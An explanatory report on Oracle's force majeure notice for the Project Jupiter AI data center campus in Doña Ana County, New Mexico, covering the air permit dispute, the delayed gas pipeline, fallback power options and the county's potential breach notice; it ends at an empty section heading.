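# Oracle's force majeure notice on its New Mexico AI data center

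## What Oracle did and which data center it concerns

Oracle is an American software company and a large supplier of computing capacity for artificial intelligence. To serve its customer OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Oracle has agreed to lease Project Jupiter, a campus of AI data centers under construction near Santa Teresa in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, close to the Mexican border. A data center is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The plans for Project Jupiter include four data centers and a dedicated power plant, with an opening in 2028.

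On 24 September 2026, Bloomberg News reported that Oracle had sent a force majeure notice to the campus's developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Oracle cited a possible delay in securing power for the campus. A force majeure clause excuses or postpones a party's contractual duty when a listed event outside its control, such as a war or a flood, prevents the party from performing it.

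The notice concerns only this campus. Oracle has not cancelled its lease there, and none of the reports suggest that it is withdrawing from its agreement with OpenAI or from any other data center. According to Bloomberg's sources, Oracle wants to delay some of its payments if Project Jupiter opens late.

### How the news came out, and what is on the record

Reuters relayed Bloomberg's story in the morning but warned that it could not verify the report. KSL ran that version as *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*. By mid-afternoon, a "person familiar with the matter" had confirmed to Reuters both the notice and the reason for it, and BNN Bloomberg ran the updated story as *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Neither agency named its sources, and they may have spoken to the same people, so the Reuters report is weaker confirmation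 than one known to rely on different sources.

On most building projects the builder is the one who needs to excuse a delay, but here the tenant, Oracle, sent the notice. Reuters' source explained that the contract makes Oracle responsible for securing power. That fits Oracle's promise in June, in *Public Review Opens for Updated Project Jupiter Power Plan* (2026), to pay for its own power and fund all of the project's energy infrastructure. The same source told Reuters that Oracle cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances.

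Oracle said publicly that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule." It also told Reuters that it was "reimagining" the project's power plan, which could refer to a change of generating equipment it announced in April or to something newer. *Oracle invokes ‘force majeure’ to shield itself from data center issues* (Sunil, 2026) quotes a fuller statement, in which Oracle called such notices "commonplace in developments of this scale". Oracle argued that companies often use them to preserve their contractual rights and that a notice does not by itself establish a delay. Blue Owl said that "this notice does not change the financial commitments to this multi-year project."

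Neither company denied the notice, and Blue Owl's wording implies that it exists. The notice doesn't contradict what Oracle said about the schedule, since a company can expect to finish on time and still want its rights protected in case it doesn't. But Oracle's statement gave no date for the "planned schedule"; the 2028 target comes from Bloomberg's report. Two weeks earlier, on 10 September, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk had told analysts that Project Jupiter would not affect Oracle's revenue and earnings forecasts for fiscal 2027. That year ends in May 2027, well before the campus is due to open, so his remark has little bearing on whether it will open on time.

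The news reports rely on unnamed people for the reason behind the notice, Oracle's aim of delaying payments, and every lease term they give. Neither Oracle nor Blue Owl appears to have published the lease or the notice, so outsiders cannot check whether the force majeure clause lists a power delay among the events that excuse Oracle.

Some leases for Project Jupiter are public, but they cover taxes and promises to Doña Ana County and are separate from the disputed lease, which covers Oracle's rent to Blue Owl. The county approved the public leases in September 2025 as part of a tax arrangement. A local journalist obtained them from a county commissioner, Manuel Sanchez, and posted them with the article *Project Jupiter's big promises are legally binding* (2025). The other parties to these leases are companies that the developers created for different parts of the project: Yucca Growth Infrastructure,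 Green Chile Ventures and a group named Red Chiles. In a provision relevant to the current trouble, the companies agreed to obtain "all necessary permits and approvals", including any air permits that the state requires.

### The parties

OpenAI is the intended user of the campus. The project is part of Stargate, a program to build AI infrastructure in the United States. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and partners including Oracle have announced a $500 billion commitment to the program.

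Oracle is the tenant at Project Jupiter and will sell the computing capacity to OpenAI. Under a data center lease, a tenant rents space equipped to house computers, usually for many years, and typically installs its own machines there. A late opening therefore affects Oracle's dealings with both its customer and the landlord it has to pay.

The landlord is Blue Owl, an alternative asset manager, which invests clients' money in assets such as private loans and property rather than ordinary shares and bonds. Blue Owl owns Stack Infrastructure, which builds data centers, leases them to technology firms, and is building this one. Reuters' source put Blue Owl's stake in the project at about $3 billion. Banks have lent another $18 billion, according to media reports that Reuters cited. BorderPlex Digital Assets, a firm from Austin, Texas, has promoted the project with Stack from the start and dealt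 with the county over the tax arrangement.

Press accounts sometimes blur these roles. Lopez (2026), in *Oracle awards nearly $1 billion in contracts to New Mexico businesses*, called Oracle "a developer" of the campus. Oracle does act like one in public, issuing the press releases, showing reporters around and announcing the construction contracts. For the purposes of the lease, however, Oracle is the tenant and the Blue Owl unit is the developer.

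The campus is to run on a microgrid, a power plant and wiring of its own that can operate without the public grid. Yucca Growth Infrastructure has applied for the air permit, the state approval of emissions that the microgrid needs before it can be built. Bloom Energy will supply the generating equipment, fuel cells that turn natural gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The original design had gas turbines and diesel generators. Oracle (2026) announced the switch to fuel cells jointly with BorderPlex in April, and the state had to review an updated application this summer because of the change.

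The local government is Doña Ana County, whose commissioners voted four to one on 19 September 2025 to approve the project's tax relief. The New Mexico Environment Department decides on the air permit.

### How big the campus is

Most reports give the size of Project Jupiter as 2.45 gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, wrote of 2.45 gigawatts "of computing power", but Oracle's April announcement referred to "up to" 2.45 gigawatts of installed fuel cells. The figure is therefore the maximum output of the power plant, and the computers will draw less if some of the cells serve cooling equipment or stand in reserve.

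*ABC-7 gets behind-the-scenes look at Project Jupiter data center construction site* (Casillas, 2026) reported that Oracle expects to install 7,000 fuel cells. Dividing the plant's total capacity by that number gives about 350 kilowatts per cell. A plant made of thousands of small units could in principle start up in stages, but every unit needs gas.

The site's area is uncertain. Reuters described a 1,400-acre campus, but Mahesh Thiagarajan, who runs Oracle's cloud infrastructure business, told Casillas and other reporters in October that "the entire campus overall" covers about 700 acres. The larger figure may include land that the project holds but does not plan to build on, though neither account explains the difference.

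### What the $165 billion measures

The $165 billion that headlines often give as Project Jupiter's price comes from the county's tax arrangement. No one has borrowed or spent that amount.

The arrangement uses industrial revenue bonds, which a county issues in its own name for a private project, mainly to reduce the project's taxes. Accounting Today's *AI data centers near tax break with $165B of phantom debt*, a Bloomberg News story from 2025, explains how this one works. The county becomes the owner of the campus on paper and leases it back to the project's companies. County ownership exempts the campus from property tax, and the companies can also buy equipment for it without paying state sales tax. An affiliate or parent of the company that benefits buys the bonds, so no outside investor lends the county anything. When the bonds mature, after 30 years at most, the company takes the property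 back.

The county neither provides nor owes the $165 billion, which the developers described to residents in the leaflet Project Jupiter (2025) as the private investment expected over the life of the project. In return for the tax relief, the companies promised to pay about $12 million a year, or $360 million over 30 years, with most going to the county and the rest to three school districts.

The company calculated the $165 billion figure for its bond application. The county's bond attorney, Chris Muirhead, told commissioners in August 2025 that the number "ties to what the company anticipates to be the capital investment" (Salas, 2025, *BOCC approve inducement for $165 billion for AI data center*). The commissioners then authorized bonds of "up to" that amount (Global Trade Magazine, 2025, *Doña Ana County Approves $165 Billion IRB for Project Jupiter*). A company in this position has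 good reason to estimate high, since the bonds cost it little and a low ceiling could leave some of its later purchases without tax relief.

The draft of Doña Ana County's *Lease Agreement* (2025) with Green Chile Ventures covers one series of bonds totaling exactly $125 billion, about three quarters of the overall total. The series has four pieces, the first for $124,999,925,000 and the other three for $25,000 each. Such round totals look more like upper limits than a construction budget.

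Blue Owl's $3 billion and the banks' $18 billion bring the financing for construction itself to $21 billion, an eighth of the headline figure. The two sums measure different things, and much of the gap is presumably computers, which wear out or become outdated and need replacing several times in 30 years. The $21 billion better reflects what lenders and investors have at stake in the buildings today.

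### How far construction had come

The most detailed recent description of the site comes from a bus tour that local reporters took on 13 October 2026, nearly three weeks after the news of the notice. Casillas saw the planned location of the fuel cells, an equipment yard and, in the distance, one of the campus's cooling centers under construction, and went inside an unfinished building. Project officials said about 4,400 construction workers were employed there, more than 600 of them from Doña Ana County. The companies had projected 2,500 workers in the 2025 county leases.

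Oracle published more figures ten days later. Lopez reported that by the end of September, 30 New Mexico firms had won contracts worth more than $994 million, in trades such as plumbing, insulation and air conditioning. Oracle said that more than $160 million of this, about a sixth, had already been paid. These numbers all come from companies with an interest in showing progress, and they don't measure how much of the campus is finished. But they make it hard to argue that Oracle or Blue Owl had stopped work because of the notice.

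Work on the microgrid, the data center's power plant, had not begun by 19 October because the developers were still waiting for the state's decision on the air permit, according to Gentin (2026) in *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*. The permit was still undecided on 30 October, when Searchlight New Mexico published *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026). In August, Stan (2026) had reported in *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* that the pipeline meant to bring gas to the fuel cells was delayed to February 2027.

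## The air permit and the gas pipeline

Project Jupiter has neither permission to build its power plant nor a pipeline to fuel it. The state decides on the plant and federal regulators decide on the pipeline, although a state official controls a short stretch of the pipeline's route. Oracle's reported reason for the notice, a possible delay in securing power, could refer to either problem or both.

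### How the campus is supposed to get its power

The gas would come from El Paso Natural Gas's existing pipeline network. Transwestern, a subsidiary of the Texas company Energy Transfer, wants to build a branch, called the Green Chile Project, from that network to the campus. It needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) describes a pipe 24 inches wide and about 17.8 miles long, with a metering station at each end. It could deliver up to 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day, or about 400 million cubic feet, which Stan put at roughly 0.4% of gas production in the lower 48 states. Transwestern's cost estimate, published in the Federal Register (2026) in February, was about $60.2 million, or about 0.3% of the $21 billion that Blue Owl and the banks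 have put into the campus.

At the campus, the gas would enter Bloom's solid oxide fuel cells. Inside each unit, steam breaks the gas into hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons and passes through a thin ceramic sheet to react with these gases. The reaction produces water and carbon dioxide and releases the electrons, which flow through a circuit as current. Because there is no flame, the cells make very little nitrogen oxide, one of the main local pollutants from turbines and diesel engines. The carbon in the gas still becomes carbon dioxide, so the cells emit less of it than turbines only if they use less gas to make the same amount of electricity.

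At full flow, the pipeline carries about 4.9 gigawatts of energy. Solid oxide cells typically turn about half of the energy in gas into electricity, which would give about the 2.45 gigawatts planned for the plant. At full load, the campus would therefore need nearly all the gas the pipeline can deliver.

Transwestern needs FERC's authorization for the pipeline and the right to cross each piece of land on the route. Yucca Growth Infrastructure needs a state air permit for the fuel cells. The wiring that carries the electricity to the buildings emits nothing, and the plan doesn't depend on a utility agreeing to connect the campus.

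### What the switch to fuel cells did to the application

Fuel cells have different emissions from the turbines and diesel generators that Oracle dropped in April, so the state could not approve the old application and let Yucca install fuel cells instead. Yucca had to submit new emissions estimates, and public review of the updated plan opened in June.

Dropping the turbines probably made the air permit easier to defend but delayed it. Oracle says the new design significantly reduces emissions, which would give opponents less to attack. But the change required a new review, which began about two years before the campus was due to open. Oracle announced the change as its own decision, which may affect whether the force majeure clause excuses the company.

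### The permit proceeding

In early July, the Environment Department agreed to hold a public hearing on the permit after high public interest and complaints, according to *New Mexico Environment Department to hold hearing for Project Jupiter data center* (Bowling, 2026). A hearing officer presides over such a hearing much as a judge would. The applicant, the department's staff and the opponents present their evidence, and the department then rules on the permit.

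The department first set the hearing for 19 October in the nearby town of Sunland Park (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). Two weeks later, the hearing was moved up to 14 September. Environmental attorneys were concerned about rushed timelines (Bowling, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality hearing moved to September*). The change cut their preparation time by five weeks, to about six.

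On 19 August, the New Mexico Environmental Law Center and the Center for Biological Diversity filed an emergency motion to remove the hearing officer, Max Shepherd. They alleged that he had favored Yucca, Oracle and the Environment Department in a series of rulings and reversals. Shepherd recused himself on 22 August. Willis (2026) pointed out in *Project Jupiter hearing officer recuses after groups allege bias* that the recusal was not a finding of bias.

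The next night, a Sunday, the New Mexico Supreme Court halted the whole proceeding until further notice (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*). Yucca asked the court to lift the stay temporarily so that the parties could keep filing documents and meeting deadlines before the hearing, and the department could appoint a new hearing officer. The justices unanimously refused (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court denies request from Project Jupiter developers*, published 1 September). With no hearing officer and no way to prepare, the department could not hold the hearing on 14 September.

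The court let the process resume on 17 September, when it rejected two challenges, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). The stay had lasted 25 days. When Bloomberg reported Oracle's notice a week after the stay ended, no court order was blocking the permit, but the project was still behind the timetable the department had set in July and still had to get through the hearing.

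In late October, Searchlight New Mexico described the permit's new timeline as unrealistic and reported that neither the department nor the hearing officer was willing to make an official decision about it. Within a week, the department and the developers jointly asked for a later hearing. *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) called this the first time the developers had wanted to slow the permit down. In late summer, by contrast, Yucca was asking the Supreme Court to let the preparations continue. The developers may have concluded that opponents could easily overturn a permit on appeal if the hearing was rushed.

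It is unclear whether the hearing officer granted the request or what date now applies. The request fits poorly with Oracle's assurance in September that the project was on schedule. Gentin noted that the buildings already built on the campus still had no power.

### The dispute over emissions

D'Ammassa's July report on the hearing put the campus's projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year, about twice those of Albuquerque, the state's largest city. The figure is most likely for the fuel cell plant, since the department was considering the updated application at that point.

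A rough calculation suggests that the published figure of 10.1 million tons of carbon dioxide a year is an upper limit, not a forecast. If the Green Chile pipeline ran at full flow all year, the carbon in its gas would make about 8.5 million tons, so the plant could not emit 10.1 million tons from that supply alone. Permit applications generally count every unit, including spares, as running at full output all year, and they include other greenhouse gases such as methane. Stan reported that Oracle had expanded its order from Bloom to 2.8 gigawatts. If all those cells were meant for this campus and ran constantly, they would emit about 9.8 million tons a year, close to the published figure. Even 8.5 million tons would be very large for a single site.

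The pollution people would breathe near the plant may matter more to the permit than the greenhouse gas total, which has attracted the most attention. Air-quality standards limit the concentration of pollutants such as nitrogen dioxide and fine particles in the surrounding air, but there is no such standard for carbon dioxide. Engineers predict concentrations with a computer model that accounts for the plant's emissions, the height and temperature of its exhaust, and local weather. A plant that emits less in total can therefore still produce a higher concentration somewhere nearby, for example if its exhaust leaves closer to the ground.

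In October, emails from the Environment Department raised doubts about these predictions. Staff noted that some estimates of pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The emails alone do not show that the plant would break a standard, because a concentration that started low can double and still be well within the legal limit. They do make it harder to assume that fuel cells resolved concerns about local pollution. They may also help explain the request for a later hearing, because the parties need time to examine such large changes in the estimates.

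Oracle defends the new design by comparing it with the old one and by pointing to how little water it needs. In a statement quoted in *New Mexico land commissioner again rejects pipeline request for Project Jupiter* (Schulz, 2026), the company said its cooling and fuel cell systems would use less water in a year than nine average American households. At about 300 gallons a day per household, that is roughly a million gallons a year, very little for a site of this size. Oracle also said it aims to run its AI data centers entirely on carbon-free electricity by 2035.

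The water claim comes from the company, but it is a strong answer if it is accurate. The 2035 goal is a weaker answer because fuel cells that run on natural gas emit carbon dioxide. To meet the goal, Oracle would have to change the fuel, capture the carbon or buy clean electricity from elsewhere. Even if the campus opened on time, it would produce seven years of emissions before the deadline.

### Who refused the pipeline

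Energy Transfer asked Stephanie Garcia Richard, New Mexico's commissioner of public lands, for two rights of way and a business lease so that the pipeline could cross 0.6 mile of state trust land, about 3% of its route. Her office manages this land, which the state holds to raise money for schools and other public institutions. She refused in March and, when the company asked her to reconsider, refused again in a letter dated 14 July.

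The land commissioner objected mostly to the data center. Schulz reported that she cited its greenhouse gas emissions and its expected effect on the state's water and natural resources. She also argued that the pipeline offered very little to the institutions her office supports. D'Ammassa (2026), in *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again*, also listed minimal revenue among the commissioner's reasons. Only the revenue objection concerns the 0.6 mile of land itself. Energy Transfer could try to meet that objection by offering to pay more, but it can do much less about the emissions of a customer's power plant.

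Garcia Richard's refusal may not be final. Her term as land commissioner finishes at the end of the year, so Energy Transfer can take its request to her successor. Federal law may offer another option. A company with a FERC certificate can use eminent domain to take a right of way through the courts in return for payment, and the US Supreme Court held in *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021) that this power extends to state-owned land. Energy Transfer could also redraw the route to avoid the trust land. Each option would take time that the original schedule did not allow for.

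### Why the date slipped from August to February

On 14 August, Transwestern told FERC that the pipeline would enter service on 1 February 2027, instead of the previous target of 15 August 2026. Oracle's shares fell as much as 4.6% on the news and closed 3.7% lower, 杨 reported in *甲骨文一度跌5%，“星际之门”关键AI数据中心配套天然气管道延期* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. 杨 blamed the delay on the state's repeated refusals to approve the route.

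FERC's records show a second reason the August date would have been impossible even if Garcia Richard had said yes. Transwestern had applied in January under a blanket certificate, a standing approval that lets a pipeline company carry out smaller projects without a full review. The company describes the project, and if nobody protests by a deadline, it may go ahead the next day. The Federal Register gave 13 April as the deadline, so the project could not have been authorized before 14 April.

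FERC staff filed a protest on the day of the deadline because Transwestern had not supplied a finding, required by FERC's rules, from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would not affect historic properties. Transwestern had until 13 May to provide the finding but still had not filed it when FERC published its schedule on 24 July. FERC therefore began treating the request as an ordinary application that needs a full decision.

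Food & Water Watch's *Environmental Orgs File Protest Against Green Chile Pipeline in Southern New Mexico* (2026) announced that the group had also protested the fast-track route, in a joint filing with the Sierra Club's Rio Grande Chapter and the Center for Biological Diversity. The groups argued that blanket certificates are for minor projects and repairs, and that a pipeline to supply a large new power plant does not qualify. A valid protest from them could also have ended the fast track, unless they withdrew it.

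In May, Oracle urged FERC to move quickly, telling it that "time is of the essence" and that a delay would jeopardize the broader aims of the project. FERC nonetheless set 4 September for its environmental assessment, the study of the pipeline's effects required before its decision. The pipeline was supposed to be carrying gas three weeks before that date. A 30-day comment period was to follow the assessment, and other agencies had until 3 December to decide on any federal permits the pipeline needs from them. The schedule gave no date for FERC's own decision.

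The new target of 1 February looks doubtful by the same calculation. Under the original plan, Transwestern allowed four months between the earliest possible authorization and the first gas. If it had received every approval on 3 December, it would have had only 60 days before the new target. Josh Garcia, a gas analyst at the consultancy Energy Aspects, said in August that the February date might be unrealistic. He expected the pipeline to open in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and he saw a risk that Energy Transfer would cancel the project if it made no real progress within months. Oracle is considering bringing in gas by truck in case the pipeline is late (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*).

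### The attorney general's objection

On 5 October, New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, submitted a filing to FERC that could also cause delay. *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026) reports that he called FERC's environmental assessment inadequate because it left out the effects of Project Jupiter itself. Torrez compared this to studying a car's fuel line while ignoring its exhaust. He argued that the pipeline "has no reason to exist other than to provide fuel for Project Jupiter."

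The dispute is about what the National Environmental Policy Act requires. Under that law, an agency may prepare just an environmental assessment only if a project has no "reasonably foreseeable significant effect" on the environment. Otherwise it must write an environmental impact statement, a longer study that could add a year or more. If FERC had to count millions of tons of emissions from the power plant, it would struggle to call the effect insignificant.

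Torrez has a good case on the facts, but the law is less favorable to him. FERC describes the pipeline as having a single customer, Green Chile Ventures, and a single purpose, generating power for the campus. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing one project need not study the effects of separate projects that supply it or depend on it. FERC already calls the campus "non-jurisdictional", meaning outside its authority. Torrez would have to persuade FERC or a court that the pipeline and the power plant are one project. Even an unsuccessful challenge could create uncertainty for Transwestern, because opponents who have formally joined the case can ask FERC to reconsider an approval and then go to a federal appeals court.

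### What has to happen before 2028

The permit and the pipeline can advance at the same time, so the campus has to wait for whichever takes longer.

To build the pipeline, Transwestern needs FERC's approval and a way across or around the 0.6 mile of trust land. Construction would then take about four months, if its original plan is a fair guide. Energy Aspects expects the pipeline to open in the second half of 2027, which would leave at least a year before the end of 2028.

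The department still has to hold the hearing and make its decision, and opponents can appeal if it grants the permit. The developers can't start building the microgrid or installing its 7,000 fuel cells until Yucca has the permit. Getting it by the middle of 2027 would require a hearing early that year and no long interruption afterwards. The developers would then have to install almost 400 cells a month, or about 136 megawatts of capacity, for 18 months to finish by the end of 2028.

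Oracle may not need the whole plant to open the campus. If the four data centers use similar amounts of power, the first would need about 1,750 cells, which the developers could install in less than five months at the same pace. A partial opening in 2028 is therefore plausible even if the pipeline isn't finished until late 2027. Full power in 2028 is much less likely, because that schedule leaves almost no time for delays from another court order, another change to the emissions modeling or a longer dispute over the pipeline's route.

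The research firm SemiAnalysis was more pessimistic even before Transwestern changed its date. It estimated in July that problems with the gas supply could delay the campus by one to two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). If SemiAnalysis was counting from the planned 2028 opening, the campus would open in 2029 or 2030.

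## Trucked gas and grid power as substitutes

Oracle has discussed two ways to power Project Jupiter if its original plan runs late. Trucks could deliver the natural gas that the delayed pipeline was meant to carry, but the fuel cells that use the gas would still need the air permit. Buying electricity from El Paso Electric, the local utility, could let the campus open without the pipeline or the permit, but it would contradict what the developers said when Doña Ana County approved the project's tax relief.

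### Trucked gas

On 8 October, two weeks after news of the notice, Bloomberg reported that Oracle might truck gas to the campus at roughly four times the cost of pipeline gas. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) summarizes that report. Oracle has run a site near Salt Lake City on trucked gas for more than a year and also uses it at a campus under construction for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas.

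The Salt Lake City trucks carry compressed natural gas, which is pipeline gas compressed to high pressure so that a useful amount fits into a trailer's tanks. Equipment at the data center lowers the pressure before the gas is used. For Project Jupiter, trailers could probably fill up along El Paso Natural Gas's existing network, which is less than 20 miles from the campus. Oracle or a contractor would first need a filling station there with large compressors.

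With trucked gas, Oracle would not have to wait for federal approval of the pipeline or for a way across the state trust land. But trucking would save time only if the fuel cells are ready before the pipeline is. If Yucca gets its air permit in the middle of 2027 and the pipeline opens later that year, trucked gas would save a few months at most. It would help much more if the dispute over the route dragged on or Energy Transfer cancelled the pipeline.

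### How many trucks the campus would need

Solid oxide fuel cells use about 6,500 British thermal units (Btu) of gas to make one kilowatt-hour of electricity. At 2.45 gigawatts, the plant would make 58.8 million kilowatt-hours a day and use about 382 billion Btu of gas.

Published emissions figures imply similar gas use. *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* (Willis, 2026) puts the campus's potential emissions at 8.8 million tons a year. If all of that were carbon dioxide from the fuel cells, they would use about 410,000 million Btu of gas a day.

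A large trailer with lightweight tanks holds about 500 million Btu of compressed gas, and older steel trailers hold much less. The table is based on the larger trailer and on illustrative prices of $3 per million Btu for pipeline gas and $12 for trucked gas.

| Power supplied | Gas per day (million Btu) | Trailers per day | One trailer every | Extra fuel cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 15,600 | 31 | 46 minutes | $51 million |
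| One of the four data centers (about 610 megawatts) | 95,600 | 191 | 7.5 minutes | $314 million |
| Whole campus (2,450 megawatts) | 382,000 | 764 | 1.9 minutes | $1.26 billion |

Trucks could not realistically supply the whole campus. If each trailer spent two hours on the site, more than 60 would be there at any moment, and a closed road would soon leave the computers without power. Liquefied gas trailers hold more, a little over 800 million Btu each, but the campus would still need about 460 of them a day.

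Robin (2026), Oracle's head of infrastructure planning, wrote in *We've Overhauled Project Jupiter's Power Plan* that the plant has "substantial redundancy" and that the project does not need all of its power. Generating even 2 gigawatts would still take more than 600 trailers of compressed gas a day.

Trucking gas for a first phase is more plausible. Nexithon Technologies refers to "dozens of trucks a day", enough for roughly 100 to 300 megawatts. Supplying one complete data center would take about eight trailers an hour, which is demanding but not absurd for an industrial site this large. The Salt Lake City site shows that Oracle can keep trucked gas flowing for a year, though not that it can do so at this scale.

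The price of trucked gas is less of an obstacle than the truck traffic. In May, Oracle warned federal regulators that its costs "would increase substantially" if the pipeline missed its August date, and gas at four times the price would do that. But Oracle might accept an extra $26 million a month for one data center rather than leave a finished building idle.

Trucks would also suit a plant that starts up in stages. Yucca's permit application lists November 2029 as the microgrid's completion date, Nexithon Technologies reported, so the early fuel cells could be running long before the last arrive. The application also lists a start-up date of around October 2026, which has already passed, so its dates are not reliable. Still, completion in late 2029 seems inconsistent with full power in 2028, however the gas is delivered.

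### How Oracle came to propose grid power

When the county approved the tax relief in September 2025, the developers said they would build a microgrid unconnected to El Paso Electric's grid, according to Deceleration's *OpenAI, Oracle to Power Massive $165B Project Jupiter Data Center Campus*. They described a gas plant of 700 to 900 megawatts. By December 2025, their permit documents showed 2,880 megawatts, according to Celaya Solutions' *Project Jupiter & El Paso Power*, a local advocacy page that cites public records.

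By July 2026, Oracle was planning a limited grid connection. Robin wrote that the only link would be a "small, residential-scale substation", mainly to supply the office building and power equipment testing and startup, with some backup in an emergency. Robin also said Oracle would love to connect the plant to the grid and sell surplus electricity to the region.

In early September, while the New Mexico Supreme Court had the air permit proceeding on hold, Oracle representatives told county commissioners that the campus could seek power from a grid provider if the fuel cells did not get their permit. Willis (2026) noted in *Oracle says Project Jupiter could turn to grid power* that this might require further county review. Manuel Sanchez, the commission's chair, told the representatives that the bond agreements assumed on-site generation, so a switch would have to come back to the commissioners.

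Oracle preferred the fuel cells. In September, the State Ethics Commission disclosed that the company reported a $3.4 million advertising campaign about the air permit. According to Nexithon Technologies, the commission said it was probably the largest lobbying advertising campaign ever disclosed in New Mexico.

KRWG's *Oracle representatives update Doña Ana County Board of Commissioners on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that at the same September presentation, Oracle announced it was seeking proposals for 2 gigawatts of new carbon-free generation. This would not solve the delay because, as Willis pointed out in October, the renewable energy may not directly power Project Jupiter. Oracle promised to "match" the campus's energy use, which generally means paying for an equal amount of clean electricity that may go to other customers.

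Oracle proposed the connection to El Paso Electric in October, but its size and timing are unclear. It could be anything from a larger version of the substation Robin described to a main supply for one or more data centers, and the difference matters a great deal to the utility.

### What El Paso Electric would need to supply the campus

El Paso Electric serves El Paso and part of southern New Mexico. Celaya Solutions puts the utility's entire system at about 2,300 megawatts, slightly less than the planned output of Project Jupiter's own power plant. The utility needs that capacity for its existing customers. To supply the whole campus, it would have to roughly double its system or buy a similar amount of power, and it would probably need new transmission lines either way.

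The 366-megawatt gas plant that El Paso Electric plans to build for Meta's data center in El Paso County, Texas, gives an idea of what a large data center requires. *El Paso Electric's application for natural gas plant clears first hurdle* (Suarez, 2026) reports that a panel of administrative law judges recommended the plant in September. The state's Public Utility Commission has since approved it, according to *Texas PUC approves El Paso Electric's $500M gas plant* (Walton, 2026). Meta must pay all the plant's costs. The plant should start in 2027 without a connection to the public grid, but it could connect later.

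So even with El Paso Electric as its supplier, Meta is getting a new plant of its own and will not start by drawing on the existing grid. Matching Project Jupiter's 2,450 megawatts would take almost seven plants of that size, costing about $3.3 billion at the same rate per megawatt.

New plants could also bring back the problems Oracle wants to avoid. Gas plants that El Paso Electric built in New Mexico would need a gas supply and air permits from the same Environment Department. Plants in Texas would not need the New Mexico permits but would need transmission lines to the campus. New Mexico's utility regulator would also have to approve any large plant or major transmission line that El Paso Electric built in the state.

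A smaller grid connection is much more realistic. One or two hundred megawatts would not be enough to open the whole campus, but it could power part of the first data center while Oracle waited for the fuel cells, if the utility had that much to spare or could buy it. Unlike trucked gas, this would let the computers start before the state decided on the permit.

SemiAnalysis looked at backup plans in July, before Oracle proposed the connection. ServerNews's headline about the study described four failed "plan Bs".

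### The county's potential breach notice

Commissioners were losing patience before they voted on the grid proposal. Earlier in 2026, Commissioner Susanna Chaparro said the project was out of compliance because the companies had not submitted documents the county requested, according to New Mexico News Port's *Project Jupiter ‘out of compliance’, say Doña Ana County Commissioners and staff*. In September, Commissioner Susie Kimble told Oracle that its information about noise and energy was hard to trust. Salas (2026), in *Doña Ana County commissioners challenge Oracle representatives during Project Jupiter presentation*, reports that commissioners raised concerns on 13 October about the company's last-minute announcements.

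Residents spoke against the El Paso Electric proposal at the commission's meeting on 27 October. Oracle's representatives said the company would not pursue the agreement without discussing it further with the county. Searchlight New Mexico's *Commissioners to notify Project Jupiter developers of potential breach of bond agreement* (2026) mentions a closed session, after which the commissioners voted 5–0 to authorize a notice of potential breach.

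Sanchez's motion let county managers and lawyers notify the project's companies of a potential breach over the power plan and instructed them to "identify a path forward" with the companies. KVIA's *Doña Ana commissioners discuss potential breach in agreement with Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that, in Sanchez's view, the industrial revenue bonds require the data center to have no connection to El Paso Electric. He said "there are ways that the company would be in breach" if it went ahead. The commissioners were therefore warning the companies about a proposal and did not find that they had already broken the agreement.

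Sanchez may be wrong about the bond agreements. *Project Jupiter's big promises are legally binding* found no pledges about energy generation in the leases the county approved in September 2025, which would leave the county without an explicit promise to enforce. But the companies and the county kept changing the agreements after the article appeared, and a later version may contain one. The agreements could also describe the project as a campus with its own microgrid, in which case a different power supply might need the county's consent even without a separate promise.

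The county has a stronger argument under another term of the leases, in which the companies pledged that the project "will not impact existing customers power reliability or costs." A small grid connection might be compatible with that pledge, especially if Oracle paid for all the new equipment, as Meta must for its plant. A connection large enough to run the campus would be much harder to defend, because El Paso Electric would have to add supply at least as fast as Oracle added computers, or its other customers would face a greater risk of shortages.

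The vote gives the county leverage because the project's tax relief comes from the bonds. Leases of this kind usually give a company time to fix a breach before the other side can end the agreement. Both sides have good reasons to negotiate. Losing the exemption would be expensive for the companies, which expect to buy far more equipment than they have so far, and the county could lose the annual payments the companies promised it and local schools in return for the tax relief.

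The dispute may also affect Oracle's position with Blue Owl. If the force majeure clause requires Oracle to look for other sources of power, Oracle can cite the El Paso Electric proposal as an attempt to do so and the county's objection as a reason it stalled.

On 1 December, Oracle presented the commissioners with a new community benefits agreement (Salas, 2026, *Oracle presents new Project Jupiter Community Benefits Agreement*). Such agreements typically promise jobs, money or other benefits to people living near a developer's project. Oracle may be trying to regain enough goodwill to reopen the question of grid power, but it is unclear whether the new agreement covers the grid connection or whether the county has sent its breach notice.

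## When a force majeure clause excuses a party

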